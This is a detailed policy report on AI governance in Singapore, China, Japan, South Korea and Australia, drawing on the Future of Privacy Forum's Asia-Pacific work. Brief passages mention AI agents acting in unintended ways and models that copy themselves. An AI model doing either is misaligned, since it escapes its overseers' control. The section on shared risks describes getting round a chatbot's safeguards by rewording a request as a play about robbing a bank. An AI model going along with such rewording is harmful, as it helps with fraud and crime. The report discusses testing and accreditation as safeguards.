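# The Future of Privacy Forum's reporting on AI governance in the Asia-Pacific, 2022 to 2025

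## The Singapore office and its account of Singapore's first AI frameworks, 2021 to 2023

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C., that studies privacy, data policy and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, official guidance and company procedures that shape how people build and use AI. Its Asia-Pacific office opened in Singapore in August 2021. From 2022 to 2025 the office reported on how governments in the region began to govern AI, from Singapore's voluntary guidance, through early responses to ChatGPT, to the AI laws of South Korea and Japan.

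Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a medical record or a location history. Data protection law sets conditions on collecting and using it, and a public body called the data protection authority enforces that law. Singapore's authority is the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). A binding rule is one that an authority can enforce, while a voluntary framework is government guidance that organisations can ignore without penalty. The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the one that offers or uses it in a product or service. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

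### FPF's funding and its claim to neutrality

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. FPF calls itself "membership-focused" in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and reports more than 220 member organisations. An earlier leaflet, *FPF Membership* (2023), describes the members as leading companies and prominent private foundations. Membership prices in FPF's *Member Levels Benefits* start at $15,000, for start-ups and non-profits, and rise to $100,000 or more. A $50,000 membership includes a place on one of FPF's regional councils. According to FPF's page about its Singapore office, the Asia-Pacific Council is a group of companies active in the region that advise on the office's activities.

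The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also fund FPF's youth and education programme. The US Department of Energy and the US National Science Foundation have funded its work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data while revealing less of it.

On its *The Asia-Pacific Team* page, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) still promises "strict neutrality" in everything its Asia-Pacific office does, towards the parties involved, countries and models of regulation. FPF also states that it does not lobby or defend its members' interests. Its annual report describes it as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy", an outlook that is compatible with neutrality between countries.

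In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, writing as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), disputed the claim. He told FPF that acting as a mediator did not mean it lacked a point of view, and cited its comments to federal agencies, its support for President Biden's executive order on AI, and a working group of state lawmakers it had convened. Cruz opposed that order, and his letter concerns only FPF's American work. FPF's ties to the Singapore government matter more for the Asian reports.

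### From data protection to AI

Clarisse Girot, the first head of the office, had worked at the French data protection authority and then led a project on cross-border data transfers at the Asian Business Law Institute, a Singapore think tank. In a launch interview with the Future of Privacy Forum, Girot said that countries in the region were writing privacy laws at an unprecedented pace, and that the laws differed so much that companies struggled to comply with all of them. The differences also left gaps in people's protection and in regulators' ability to cooperate. FPF calls this fragmentation, a theme that recurs in the office's later work on AI. Girot wanted the office to serve as a "universal adapter" between the systems. Its first large project, with the Asian Business Law Institute, compared the rules on consent in 14 jurisdictions. The study became relevant again once developers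 were training AI on data from the web.

Josh Lee Kok Thong took over the office in mid-2022 and still leads it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Announces new APAC Director* (2022) lists AI governance, data flows and immersive technologies as particular focuses under Lee. In an interview the same month, the Forum's *Meet Josh Lee Kok Thong, FPF Asia Pacific’s Managing Director*, Lee spoke of a "centrist position" from which the office would help regulators decide why, how and when to regulate.

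A privacy organisation has good reasons to cover AI. Developers train many AI systems on personal data, and deployers use them to make decisions about individuals. In Singapore, the body that enforces privacy law also wrote the country's first general AI guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body for the digital and media sectors, acts as this body, the PDPC, under the data protection act.

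Lee had worked at the PDPC for three years and helped draft that guidance. The PDPC had hosted the office's inaugural event in 2021, and in 2024 FPF gave the Government of Singapore its first Global Responsible AI Leadership Award. FPF is therefore well informed about Singapore but close to its government, and FPF's account is worth checking against government documents and outside assessments.

### The Model AI Governance Framework

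The Future of Privacy Forum published its account in the spring of 2023 in a long blog post, *AI Verify*. The post begins with the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore released at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and revised a year later. The framework is voluntary, and companies of any size in any industry can use it.

The second edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) has two guiding principles. The first is that organisations using AI in decision-making should ensure that the process is "explainable, transparent and fair". The second is that AI solutions should be "human-centric", with people's well-being and safety as primary considerations. The PDPC concedes that nobody can attain perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, but asks organisations to come as close as they can.

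The principles then turn into practices in four areas. A bank that processes loan applications with AI, a use that the PDPC itself mentions, can illustrate them:

- **Internal governance.** The bank decides who is responsible for the system, trains those people, and sets up reporting so that the right level of management knows how the system is performing.
- **Human involvement.** The bank weighs how probable and how severe a harmful decision would be. It can then keep an employee in the loop to make each decision, place one over the loop to supervise and step in, or leave the system to decide by itself. The second edition added further considerations, such as whether the harm is reversible.
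- **Operations management.** The bank checks where its data came from and how accurate it is, looks for bias, uses separate datasets for training and testing, and reviews the model regularly.
- **Communication.** The bank tells applicants in simple language that it uses AI and how this may affect them, and gives them a way to ask for a review.

Two companion documents give practical help: a self-assessment checklist and a collection of cases in which organisations applied the recommendations.

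FPF's summary is faithful to the original except for its claim that the framework does not concern the development phase of AI. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy AI, but the PDPC describes operations management as covering issues in "developing, selecting and maintaining AI models", and notes that some organisations build their own systems. A bank with an in-house data science team, for example, would find a good deal about development in the framework.

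### Two reasons for a light touch

FPF gives two reasons why Singapore chose guidance over law. First, the government sees AI as a way to develop the economy and improve citizens' lives, and it does not want heavy regulation to stifle innovation and investment. Second, Singapore is small. FPF calls it a "price-taker", an economics term for a seller with too little of the market to influence the price. Larger powers will settle the global rules, so Singapore would rather "take the world where it is" than invent its own principles.

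The PDPC's text supports the second reason, since it excludes writing new ethical principles from the framework's scope and turns existing ones into practices. In May 2022 the minister responsible, Josephine Teo, offered a further reason that FPF's two do not quite cover. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2022), Teo argued that no playbook existed for regulating the digital domain, so the government would work with technology companies to find rules it could implement and enforce. On that view, voluntary guidance is partly a way to learn what a workable law would look like.

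The light touch applies to rules written specifically for AI. Companies that use AI in Singapore must still comply with binding law, and the PDPC warned in the framework that following it would not excuse them from doing so. The Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* points out that existing law already covers many harms from AI. It adds that the PDPC has published enforcement decisions since 2016, including penalties totalling S$1 million in a case involving the health group SingHealth. Singapore has also legislated against deepfakes in elections. Lee later told Andrews, in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, that the government prefers clarification and testing, and passes new laws only when it has to.

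### How AI Verify works

Singapore next turned to testing AI systems. FPF traces this step to February 2020, when the European Commission set out plans for an AI law that observers expected to apply to companies outside Europe. Singapore kept its voluntary approach, but in FPF's reading the PDPC began to prepare for closer oversight of AI, under which companies would need a way to show that their systems met a standard. On 25 May 2022, again at Davos, Teo launched AI Verify as a pilot.

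AI Verify has two parts. The Testing Framework sets out what to check, and the Toolkit is software for running the tests and recording the results. The framework covers eleven principles, grouped into five "pillars". For each principle, an organisation may have to run a technical test on the AI model, produce documents as evidence of its procedures, or do both.

| Pillar | Principle | Technical test | Document check |
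|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency | No | Yes |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability | Yes | Yes |
| | Repeatability and reproducibility | No | Yes |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | No | Yes |
| | Security | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |
| | Robustness | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Fairness | Yes | Yes |
| | Data governance | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |
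| Management and oversight | Accountability | No | Yes |
| | Human agency and oversight | No | Yes |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |

Only three of the eleven principles involved a technical test: explainability, robustness and fairness. Five depended on documents alone, and three had no assessment at all. Data governance was among these last three, which is a little surprising because a data protection authority helped to launch the tool. An outside review of the software, in Lim and Chng's *Verifying AI* (2024), is consistent with this count. It listed seven testing functions in the Toolkit: three for explainability, two for fairness and two for robustness.

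For each principle, the framework provides a definition, testable criteria, a testing process for each criterion, a metric and, where one exists, a threshold. FPF uses the example of explainability, which the framework defines as the ability to assess the factors that led to a system's decision, as well as the system's overall behaviour and implications. Two criteria follow from this definition.

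The first criterion is that the developer runs methods that help users understand what drives the model's output. The process is a technical test of how much each input, or feature, contributed to a result. The metric is the list of those contributions, which the developer obtains with an established tool such as SHAP or LIME.

SHAP divides a single result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan model uses only income and existing debt, and gives the average applicant 50 points and one particular applicant 30. The expected score would be 40 if only this applicant's income were known, and 45 if only the debt were known. SHAP adds the two facts in each possible order and averages the changes. Income lowers the score by 10 points when it is added first and by 15 when it is added second, so its contribution is −12.5. Debt lowers the score by 5 points when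 added first and by 10 when added second, so its contribution is −7.5, and the two contributions add up to the full 20-point difference.

The second criterion is that the developer shows a preference for models that can explain their decisions or that people can interpret by default. No calculation can settle this, so the process is to document the reasons for choosing the model, the risks and the trade-offs, and the metric is whether that documentation exists.

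IMDA set no thresholds in the pilot version, so the last level was empty for both criteria. It reasoned that AI, its uses and the methods of testing it were all changing too fast. It planned to collect results from users and add thresholds for particular contexts later. The bank in the example would learn that income counted against the applicant by 12.5 points, but not whether that was too much or how good an explanation has to be.

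### What a good result does not show

AI Verify had no pass mark. FPF told readers that the tool does not define ethical standards, and that using it does not guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias.

Organisations also tested themselves. The Toolkit runs on the organisation's own computers, so the organisation's code and training data stay in-house, which removes one of the main objections companies have to outside audits. But the organisation also controls the inputs to the test. In the fairness test, for instance, the system's owner specifies the sensitive attributes, so if a bank tests for bias by sex but not age, its report will not show whether the system is biased by age. For the document checks, the final report lists whether each document is present but does not assess its quality.

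FPF nonetheless wrote that AI Verify "provides verifiability", because owners can use it to demonstrate their claims about their systems. That seems too generous for the pilot version. A customer could see from a report which tests the owner had run and their results, which was more than most companies offered at the time. But the customer could not have verified those results without the model and the data, or an independent party with access to both.

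### FPF's conditions for success, and later events

FPF closed its 2023 post with conditions that AI Verify would have to meet to succeed. The tool would have to be free or inexpensive. IMDA would have to convince organisations of its value by showing that the tests were sound, worked on newer and larger kinds of AI, and did not endanger trade secrets. The tool would also have to stay relevant to rules elsewhere, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST.

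Singapore met the condition on cost almost at once. On 7 June 2023 Teo announced that AI Verify would become open source, as Privacy World's *Singapore open sources world's first AI governance testing framework and toolkit* (2023) reported. The government also set up the AI Verify Foundation to involve outside programmers and companies in the work, according to the official announcement in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). Free access alone did not bring wide use. A year later Lim and Chng found just 14 active contributors to the code and little activity.

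They also found that the Toolkit could handle conventional models that sort or score tables and images, but not large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. One early user had struggled to test a human resources chatbot with the Toolkit. The AI Verify Foundation responded with a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot. In 2025, IMDA extended the Testing Framework to generative AI, for which Singapore had already issued a separate governance framework.

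The larger change was a move away from self-testing. On 11 February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025) explains that the pilot paired organisations deploying generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 30 organisations took part. A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed that summer. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Thirty applications is a modest number for a scheme open to the world, but these were real products, tested by someone other than their owners. In one test, a testing firm examined a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up clinical guidelines.

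To establish which outside firms are competent to test AI systems, the AI Verify Foundation accredits them for 12 months at a time, free of charge, and it has now announced the first batch. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cautions that accreditation covers a firm's ability to test for a defined set of risks and does not certify any AI system as safe. Firms must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore, which reflects the government's desire for a testing industry as well as safer AI. The Foundation is not independent of the state. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) identifies it as a subsidiary of IMDA.

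The missing thresholds have proved harder to supply. In July 2025, three years after the launch, Teo was still hoping that companies would help to start "soft" standards that might eventually grow into formal ones. The systems that need testing have also changed again. On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit followed accounts of agents acting in unintended ways, and that testers use it to examine which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit and the accreditation scheme among three measures that IMDA announced that day.

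AI Verify's record on international relevance is mixed. In 2023, IMDA and NIST published a table that matches AI Verify's checks to the US risk management framework, and in 2025 they published a second one for generative AI. A company that has done the work for one framework can see how much of the other it has covered. Andrews reports similar mappings to the international code of conduct known as the Hiroshima Process and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. All of these are voluntary. Andrews lists no mapping to the EU's AI Act, the binding law whose approach helped prompt AI Verify.

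## How five governments responded to generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's instruction, called a prompt. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, governments soon had to decide how to treat systems that almost anyone could use for many purposes. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and similar guidance elsewhere in the region were of limited help because officials had written them before such systems reached the public.

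In April 2023, FPF's Asia-Pacific office began studying how Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were responding to generative AI. Dominic Paulger, the office's policy manager, wrote the resulting report, *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (2024), and found that only China had enacted binding rules for generative AI. The other four governments relied mostly on consultation, guidance and existing laws.

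### How FPF made the report

Paulger compared the laws, guidelines, consultation papers and enforcement decisions that public bodies in the five countries had published. FPF summarised these documents in a long appendix, also released separately as *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (2024). The summaries are more detailed than the comparisons Paulger draws from them, so they are useful for checking the main text.

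Two roundtables also informed the report. FPF held the first with Singapore's PDPC on 21 July 2023. In *FPF at Singapore PDP Week 2023*, Pang, Guañuna and colleagues count more than 80 participants from companies, universities, the legal sector, international organisations and regulators. Of the seven people who opened the discussion, three worked for Microsoft, Google and Meta. Participants generally wanted companies to try applying existing principles to the new technology before governments turned to binding law. FPF held the second roundtable online in October 2023 to reach a wider group.

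Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the report's recommendations came from companies that the AI rules would affect. This matters less for the report's descriptions of those rules, which anyone can compare with the original documents.

The report covers general rules for private organisations that develop or deploy AI. Paulger left out sector-specific rules (such as those for health and finance), the duties of public bodies, intellectual property, competition, labour, and environmental, social and governance risks.

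The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) hosted the report's launch with the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, and South Korean officials spoke at the event, according to FPF's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024). FPF reissued the file in April 2025 without updating the text, which still describes the Korean AI bill as unenacted, although South Korea had promulgated an AI law that January.

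### Legal force, lead agencies and the division of duties

Paulger compares the responses by legal effect, the body in charge, and how they divide duties among the organisations that build and offer AI.

| Country | Main responses | Legal force | Lead bodies | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Expert report, public consultation, online safety guidance | Voluntary | Industry department, eSafety Commissioner | "Service providers", in the online safety guidance |
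| China | Interim Measures, rules on synthetic media, security standard | Binding regulations | Cyberspace Administration of China | "Service providers" |
| Japan | Guidelines for AI businesses, data protection notices | Voluntary guidelines, existing data protection law | Economy and communications ministries, data protection authority | Developers, providers and business users separately |
| Singapore | Discussion paper, draft framework | Voluntary | IMDA | Each party according to its control over the system |
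| South Korea | AI bill, data protection policy | Bill pending, existing data protection law | Science ministry, data protection authority | Organisations that process personal data, stage by stage |

Paulger concludes that most of the five governments did not appear to be planning binding rules for generative AI. Australia fits this description less well than Japan or Singapore. In its January 2024 response to a consultation on safe AI, the Australian government promised a voluntary safety standard but was also considering mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses. These could include independent testing, public reports on a system's limitations, and a named person responsible for safety.

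Members of South Korea's parliament had introduced an AI bill in 2021 that would have imposed extra reporting duties on systems that might threaten people's rights and interests. While the bill was pending, the data protection authority, the PIPC, investigated OpenAI and published a policy on using personal data in AI. It also planned a scheme to exempt some AI businesses from certain data protection duties while they tried out new products.

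The division of duties is clearest in Japan's Guidelines for AI Business Operators, which the economy ministry, METI, released in final form in April 2024. If a small firm builds a travel chatbot on another company's language model and a hotel chain uses it to answer guests, the model's developer should control the quality of the training data and document how it built the system. The small firm, as the "provider", should check that the hotel's use is within the range the developer intended. The hotel, as the business user, should be careful with guests' personal information and understand how accurate the chatbot is before relying on its answers.

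China's rules, by contrast, place almost all the duties on the "provider", which covers anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public, including through a programming interface. The model's developer, the small firm and perhaps the hotel could all be providers, and the rules do not specify how they should divide the duties.

### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of its generative AI rules on 11 April 2023. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August. FPF published an analysis of each version by two guest authors, Yirong Sun of New York University and Jingxian Zeng of the University of Hong Kong, whose views are their own.

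In June 2023, Sun and Zeng argued in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that the CAC was mainly worried that people would use generative AI to spread sensitive or false information and so sway or mobilise the public. Zou and Zhang also single out the safety and security of content in their study of the final Measures.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English translation, require both providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Other duties would be familiar in most countries. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, take steps against discrimination, label generated images and video, and handle complaints.

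The final version was considerably softer than the draft:

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", without a definition | The same, but research and internal use are expressly exempt |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
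| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal content | Providers must prevent its recurrence within three months | Providers must stop and remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service | Only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
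| Profiling users from their input | Prohibited | No express ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the Measures themselves |

The change on training data matters in practice because a company that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot guarantee that all of them are true, but it can filter out unreliable sources. Sun and Zeng's second post, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, links such changes to comments from legal experts and from companies including Baidu and SenseTime.

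Sun and Zeng describe the direction of the changes well but are less reliable on some details. They write that the CAC removed all references to fines, yet Article 21 directs regulators to the penalties in other laws. One of these is the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, according to the law firm White & Case's 2024 tracker of AI rules. A provider could therefore face a much larger fine than any in the draft. Sun and Zeng also write that inspectors can now explicitly demand training data and algorithms. In the translation, providers must explain their data and algorithms and give "necessary technical, data, and other supports", which might include handing them over, though this is not explicit.

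The CAC issued the final Measures jointly with six other agencies. According to guest authors Sun and Zeng, some of these agencies, such as the science and industry ministries, are responsible for promoting AI. Their account of who is in charge is more precise than that of Paulger, who calls China's approach centralised and credits the CAC with all the binding regulations.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned the Measures into detailed requirements. A provider must assess each source of training data before using it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or harmful". It must check its training data against at least 10,000 keywords and test its model with at least 2,000 questions. These checks cover 31 types of risk, from discrimination and infringement of intellectual property to violations of socialist values. Users must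 be able to opt out of having their input used for training in no more than four clicks. A provider should take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row, or five times in a day.

China set numerical thresholds within seven months of the Measures taking effect, whereas AI Verify had no thresholds. Numerical thresholds make compliance easier to check, but a system that meets them is not necessarily safe in general. A chatbot could pass partly because it avoids political topics that users elsewhere would expect it to discuss.

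Sun and Zeng noted reports that eleven companies had completed their filings by early September 2023. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had registered another 955 applications under a simpler procedure for products that use a model already on file.

Sun and Zeng also thought that a comprehensive AI law might soon follow. China still had none in November 2026, when officials promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Regulators have instead added narrow rules for particular technologies, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach.

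One set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI companions that offer continuing emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and must remind those who show signs of dependence that they are dealing with an AI. Authorities also enforce the content rules through campaigns. By early September 2026, one campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

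### Singapore's framework for generative AI

Singapore started with a discussion paper, which IMDA wrote with Aicadium, a local AI company, and published in June 2023. It proposed six areas for governing generative AI. In January 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation expanded these to nine in a draft Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, adding incident reporting, security and content provenance. The nine dimensions are:

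- **Accountability.** Each party should bear responsibility according to how much control it has over the system. Cloud computing companies already divide duties with their customers in this way.
- **Data.** Governments should explain how privacy and copyright law apply to training data, and developers should control its quality.
- **Trusted development and deployment.** Developers should follow basic safety practices and disclose information about their models in a standard format, much like a food label.
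- **Incident reporting.** Companies need a process for reporting security flaws and incidents.
- **Testing and assurance.** Independent firms should test systems using common methods, and accreditation could show which firms are competent.
- **Security.** Developers should build in protection from the start and create new tools, such as filters that detect unsafe prompts.
- **Content provenance.** Watermarks and cryptographic records can show that AI made or altered a piece of content.
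- **Safety and alignment research.** Countries should coordinate research on keeping advanced models under human control.
- **AI for public good.** Governments should widen access to AI, use it in public services and help workers gain new skills.

A bank could use the 2020 framework to decide who should supervise its loan model, but much of the newer document consists of tasks for governments, researchers and the industry as a whole. It leaves open some of the hardest questions, such as who should pay when a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. On that question, IMDA only asked policymakers to consider updating their laws. Paulger notes that proposals of this kind are very broad and that businesses are not necessarily expected to adopt them.

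IMDA and the Foundation published the final framework on 30 May 2024, a week after FPF announced its report, and kept all nine dimensions. In January 2026 IMDA added a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent.

### How far the five governments agreed

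Despite these differences, Paulger finds an "emerging consensus" on five risks:

- **Factual errors.** A language model predicts likely words and does not check whether they are true. It can defame someone or give useless health advice in fluent prose.
- **Lack of transparency.** If outsiders do not know how a system works or what data its developer used, they will struggle to explain its output or decide who is liable for it.
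- **Misuse of personal data.** Developers may train models on information that people put online for other purposes, and a model may later reproduce it.
- **Malicious use.** People can use generative AI for fraud, malware, abusive images or disinformation. Some get around a chatbot's safeguards by rewording a request, for instance by asking for a one-act play about how to rob a bank.
- **Bias.** Training data may contain old stereotypes or too few examples of some groups, and the model may repeat or amplify the distortion.

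Paulger also finds that all five governments wanted organisations to have internal policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and to publish information about their systems. At least four wanted organisations to assess their systems' impact, control data quality, run a privacy programme, take security measures such as testing and monitoring, and label AI-generated content.

Paulger includes labelling among the measures that at least four governments supported, but later says that support for it was unanimous. Four looks like the safer figure, because FPF's summaries of the South Korean documents don't mention any measure for labelling generated content.

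Governments sometimes named the same measure but asked different things of companies. Labelling AI-generated content, for example, was a legal duty in China. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner recommended it as good practice, and the government listed it among guardrails it might later require. Singapore's draft discussed the technology and the policies needed to support it. In 2024, a company that did not label its AI-generated images could therefore be breaking a generative AI regulation in China, but not in any of the other four countries.

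The list of risks has a similar weakness. South Korea's entry rests largely on the work of its data protection authority, the PIPC, whose policy named two broad dangers. These were privacy infringement and threats to a person's identity, including false information and deepfakes. Bias appears in FPF's summary only as something to reduce in the data. The report's scope also affected the result, because it does not cover intellectual property. Australia, China, Japan and Singapore all raised that subject in their documents, and four governments are enough for Paulger to count a measure as common ground.

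Paulger acknowledges twice that the responses are too diverse for a "fully like-for-like comparison". The finding is still modestly useful, because a company that tests and documents its systems and manages its data well will have done work relevant in all five countries, but it cannot tell from the list whether it has complied with the law in any of them.

### The argument about fragmentation

FPF's main recommendation is that governments align their rules before they diverge further. In Paulger's account, each country is developing rules by itself, and several regulators within a country may deal with the same system. In Australia, for example, four regulators jointly examined what language models meant for consumer protection, competition, the media, privacy and online safety. Paulger argues that overlapping or conflicting rules could make compliance more expensive, which could discourage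 companies from investing in useful technology or offering it widely. People's data could also be better protected in one country than in another.

All of this is plausible, but Paulger says only that it may happen and does not estimate the cost. White & Case likewise warned in 2024 that inconsistent rules increased the risks for international businesses. Both FPF and White & Case have multinational companies among their members or clients, and these companies gain most directly from common rules.

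Paulger suggests the Hiroshima AI Process as a basis for alignment. Japan launched the process in 2023 as president of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. In December 2023, G7 ministers endorsed a framework that includes guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should test their systems before and after release, report publicly on capabilities and limitations, and share information about incidents. Japan encourages companies to follow the code in its guidelines for businesses.

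Many of these measures overlap with those Paulger found in the region, but Japan is the only one of the five countries in the G7. The code also covers dangers outside the five shared risks, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. A government may agree with the code on transparency reports and still have no policy on those dangers.

There is also a good case for letting countries differ, though the report gives it little space. Paulger accepts that divergence is unsurprising in such a diverse region, which has no equivalent of the EU to coordinate it. Some differences are also deliberate. China uses its rules partly to control political information, and its democratic neighbours have good reason not to align their rules with China's on that point. In 2024, nobody knew which rules would work. If one country tries mandatory filings and another voluntary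 testing, others can learn from the results, whereas a mistake in a common rule would affect everyone.

Governments can reduce some of the costs without adopting the same rules. Several roundtable participants wanted common definitions of terms such as "foundation model" (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). Tables like the one that matches AI Verify to the American risk framework also help. FPF's call for "interoperability" is most convincing when it means measures like these.

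Paulger's other recommendation to governments was that regulators explain how existing law applies to generative AI, above all data protection law, which all five countries already had. Regulators could do this without international agreement. By May 2024 only the Japanese and South Korean data protection authorities had issued such guidance, and Paulger considered it preliminary.

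## What data protection law meant for training AI on web data

In May 2024 four of the five governments had no binding rules for generative AI, but all five had data protection laws and authorities to enforce them. Developers train language models on huge collections of text that include names, opinions, medical histories and other personal data. Paulger therefore treats data protection law as one of the main sources of enforceable duties for organisations that develop or deploy generative AI.

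Data protection law is of little use if a chatbot gives a user bad advice about wiring a plug. Paulger lists other laws that might apply to harmful output, such as criminal, defamation and online safety law. But these mostly concern what a system produces, while data protection law applies as soon as a developer collects personal data.

### Why developers cannot rely on consent

An organisation generally needs a legal basis to collect or use personal data, and the best known is consent. In their 2022 comparison of consent rules, FPF and the Asian Business Law Institute found that the other bases differed from country to country and that many laws offered few of them. A company active in several countries would therefore probably have to organise its compliance around consent, the main "common denominator", especially for sensitive data such as health or criminal records, which most of these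 laws protect more strictly.

Consent works badly for AI training. Suppose a firm trains a language model on a web crawl, which is text that a program has copied from billions of web pages. One page is a dentist's staff profile, another is a woman's account of her depression, and a third is a forum post in which a user names a neighbour who has a criminal record.

The firm cannot realistically ask these people for permission. As Paulger explains, it has no feasible way to identify everyone in the data and may have no contact details for those it can identify. Some, like the neighbour, may not know that the information is online.

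### The alternatives in five countries

Paulger considers three alternatives to consent. Some laws make an exception for publicly available data, and some for research. Others accept legitimate interests, a basis that requires the organisation's interest to outweigh the harm to the person. The table shows the most promising route for the firm in each country in 2024, based on FPF's summaries of the laws.

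| Country | Ordinary data (the dentist's profile) | Sensitive data (the post about depression) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No consent if the data is reasonably necessary, the firm collects it lawfully and fairly, and asking the person is impracticable | Consent |
| China | Public data, within reason, unless the person refuses or the use may significantly affect them | Consent |
| Japan | No consent if the firm specifies its purpose and keeps to it | Consent, unless the person or certain institutions published the data |
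| Singapore | Public data, or legitimate interests after a risk assessment | The same |
| South Korea | Legitimate interests that clearly outweigh the person's rights | Consent |

For ordinary data, Singapore is the easiest of the five. The firm can use the dentist's profile if it was public at the time of the crawl, and does not have to check whether it still is. Australia does not require consent for ordinary data, but it has no exception for public data, legitimate interests or research. The firm would mainly struggle there to show that copying people's details in bulk without telling them is fair.

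Paulger doubts that the firm could rely on China's exception, because training might significantly affect the people in the data. In April 2023, for example, newspapers reported that ChatGPT had falsely linked a law professor to sexual harassment and an Australian mayor to a bribery conviction. The worry is reasonable, but any chatbot might say something false about anyone, so on this reading the exception would hardly ever cover AI training. Generative AI services have entered the Chinese market despite this doubt.

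In South Korea, the firm would have to argue that its interest in building the model clearly outweighs the dentist's rights. Paulger thought this possible, particularly if the firm took steps to prevent defamatory output, but expected companies to hesitate until the authorities gave guidance. FPF's appendix, but not its main analysis, mentions that the PIPC's August 2023 policy also allowed the use of public data that a company had pseudonymised, for instance by replacing names with codes.

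The research exceptions are of little use to a commercial developer. Singapore's exception covers using data but not collecting it, so it cannot justify collecting data from the web. In Japan, the developer would have to obtain the sensitive data from an academic institution and process it jointly with one, at least partly for academic research.

Sensitive data is the larger obstacle. Australia, China and South Korea all require consent for it, and Paulger finds no exception in their laws that would generally cover AI training. A crawl of billions of pages will almost certainly include some sensitive data, so these laws, taken literally, would prevent a developer from using an unfiltered crawl. A firm can filter out much of this data, but it cannot be sure of finding all of it and has to accept some legal risk for the rest.

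### What Japan's exception covers

Paulger's main text is misleading about Japan, and FPF's own table contradicts it. The text groups Japan with Singapore and suggests that developers would have little difficulty, because the relevant rules "appear to only require that the personal data is available to the public".

Japanese law does not normally require consent to collect ordinary personal data, so a firm does not need an exception for public data to collect it. The firm must still specify its purpose and either notify people of it or publish it. The exception matters for sensitive data, where it applies only if the person concerned, a government body, an academic research institution or another body that the regulations permit published the information.

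The firm could therefore use the woman's post about her own depression but not the forum post about the neighbour's criminal record, although anyone can read that one. A developer that relied on Paulger's main text might use both. The Legal 500's *Japan*, written by lawyers, lists the collection of public data that includes sensitive information as one of two legal uncertainties that had attracted attention in AI development.

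### Data from users and existing customers

Consent is more practical when the data comes from a chatbot's own users, because the company already has a relationship with them and can ask when they sign up. In Singapore, the company can also rely on "deemed consent by notification", which requires it to assess the likely impact, tell users what it plans to do and give them a reasonable time to object.

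One complication in this case, which Paulger does not discuss, is that people often type in information about others. If a user asks a chatbot how to support a friend with cancer, the user's consent does not obviously cover the friend.

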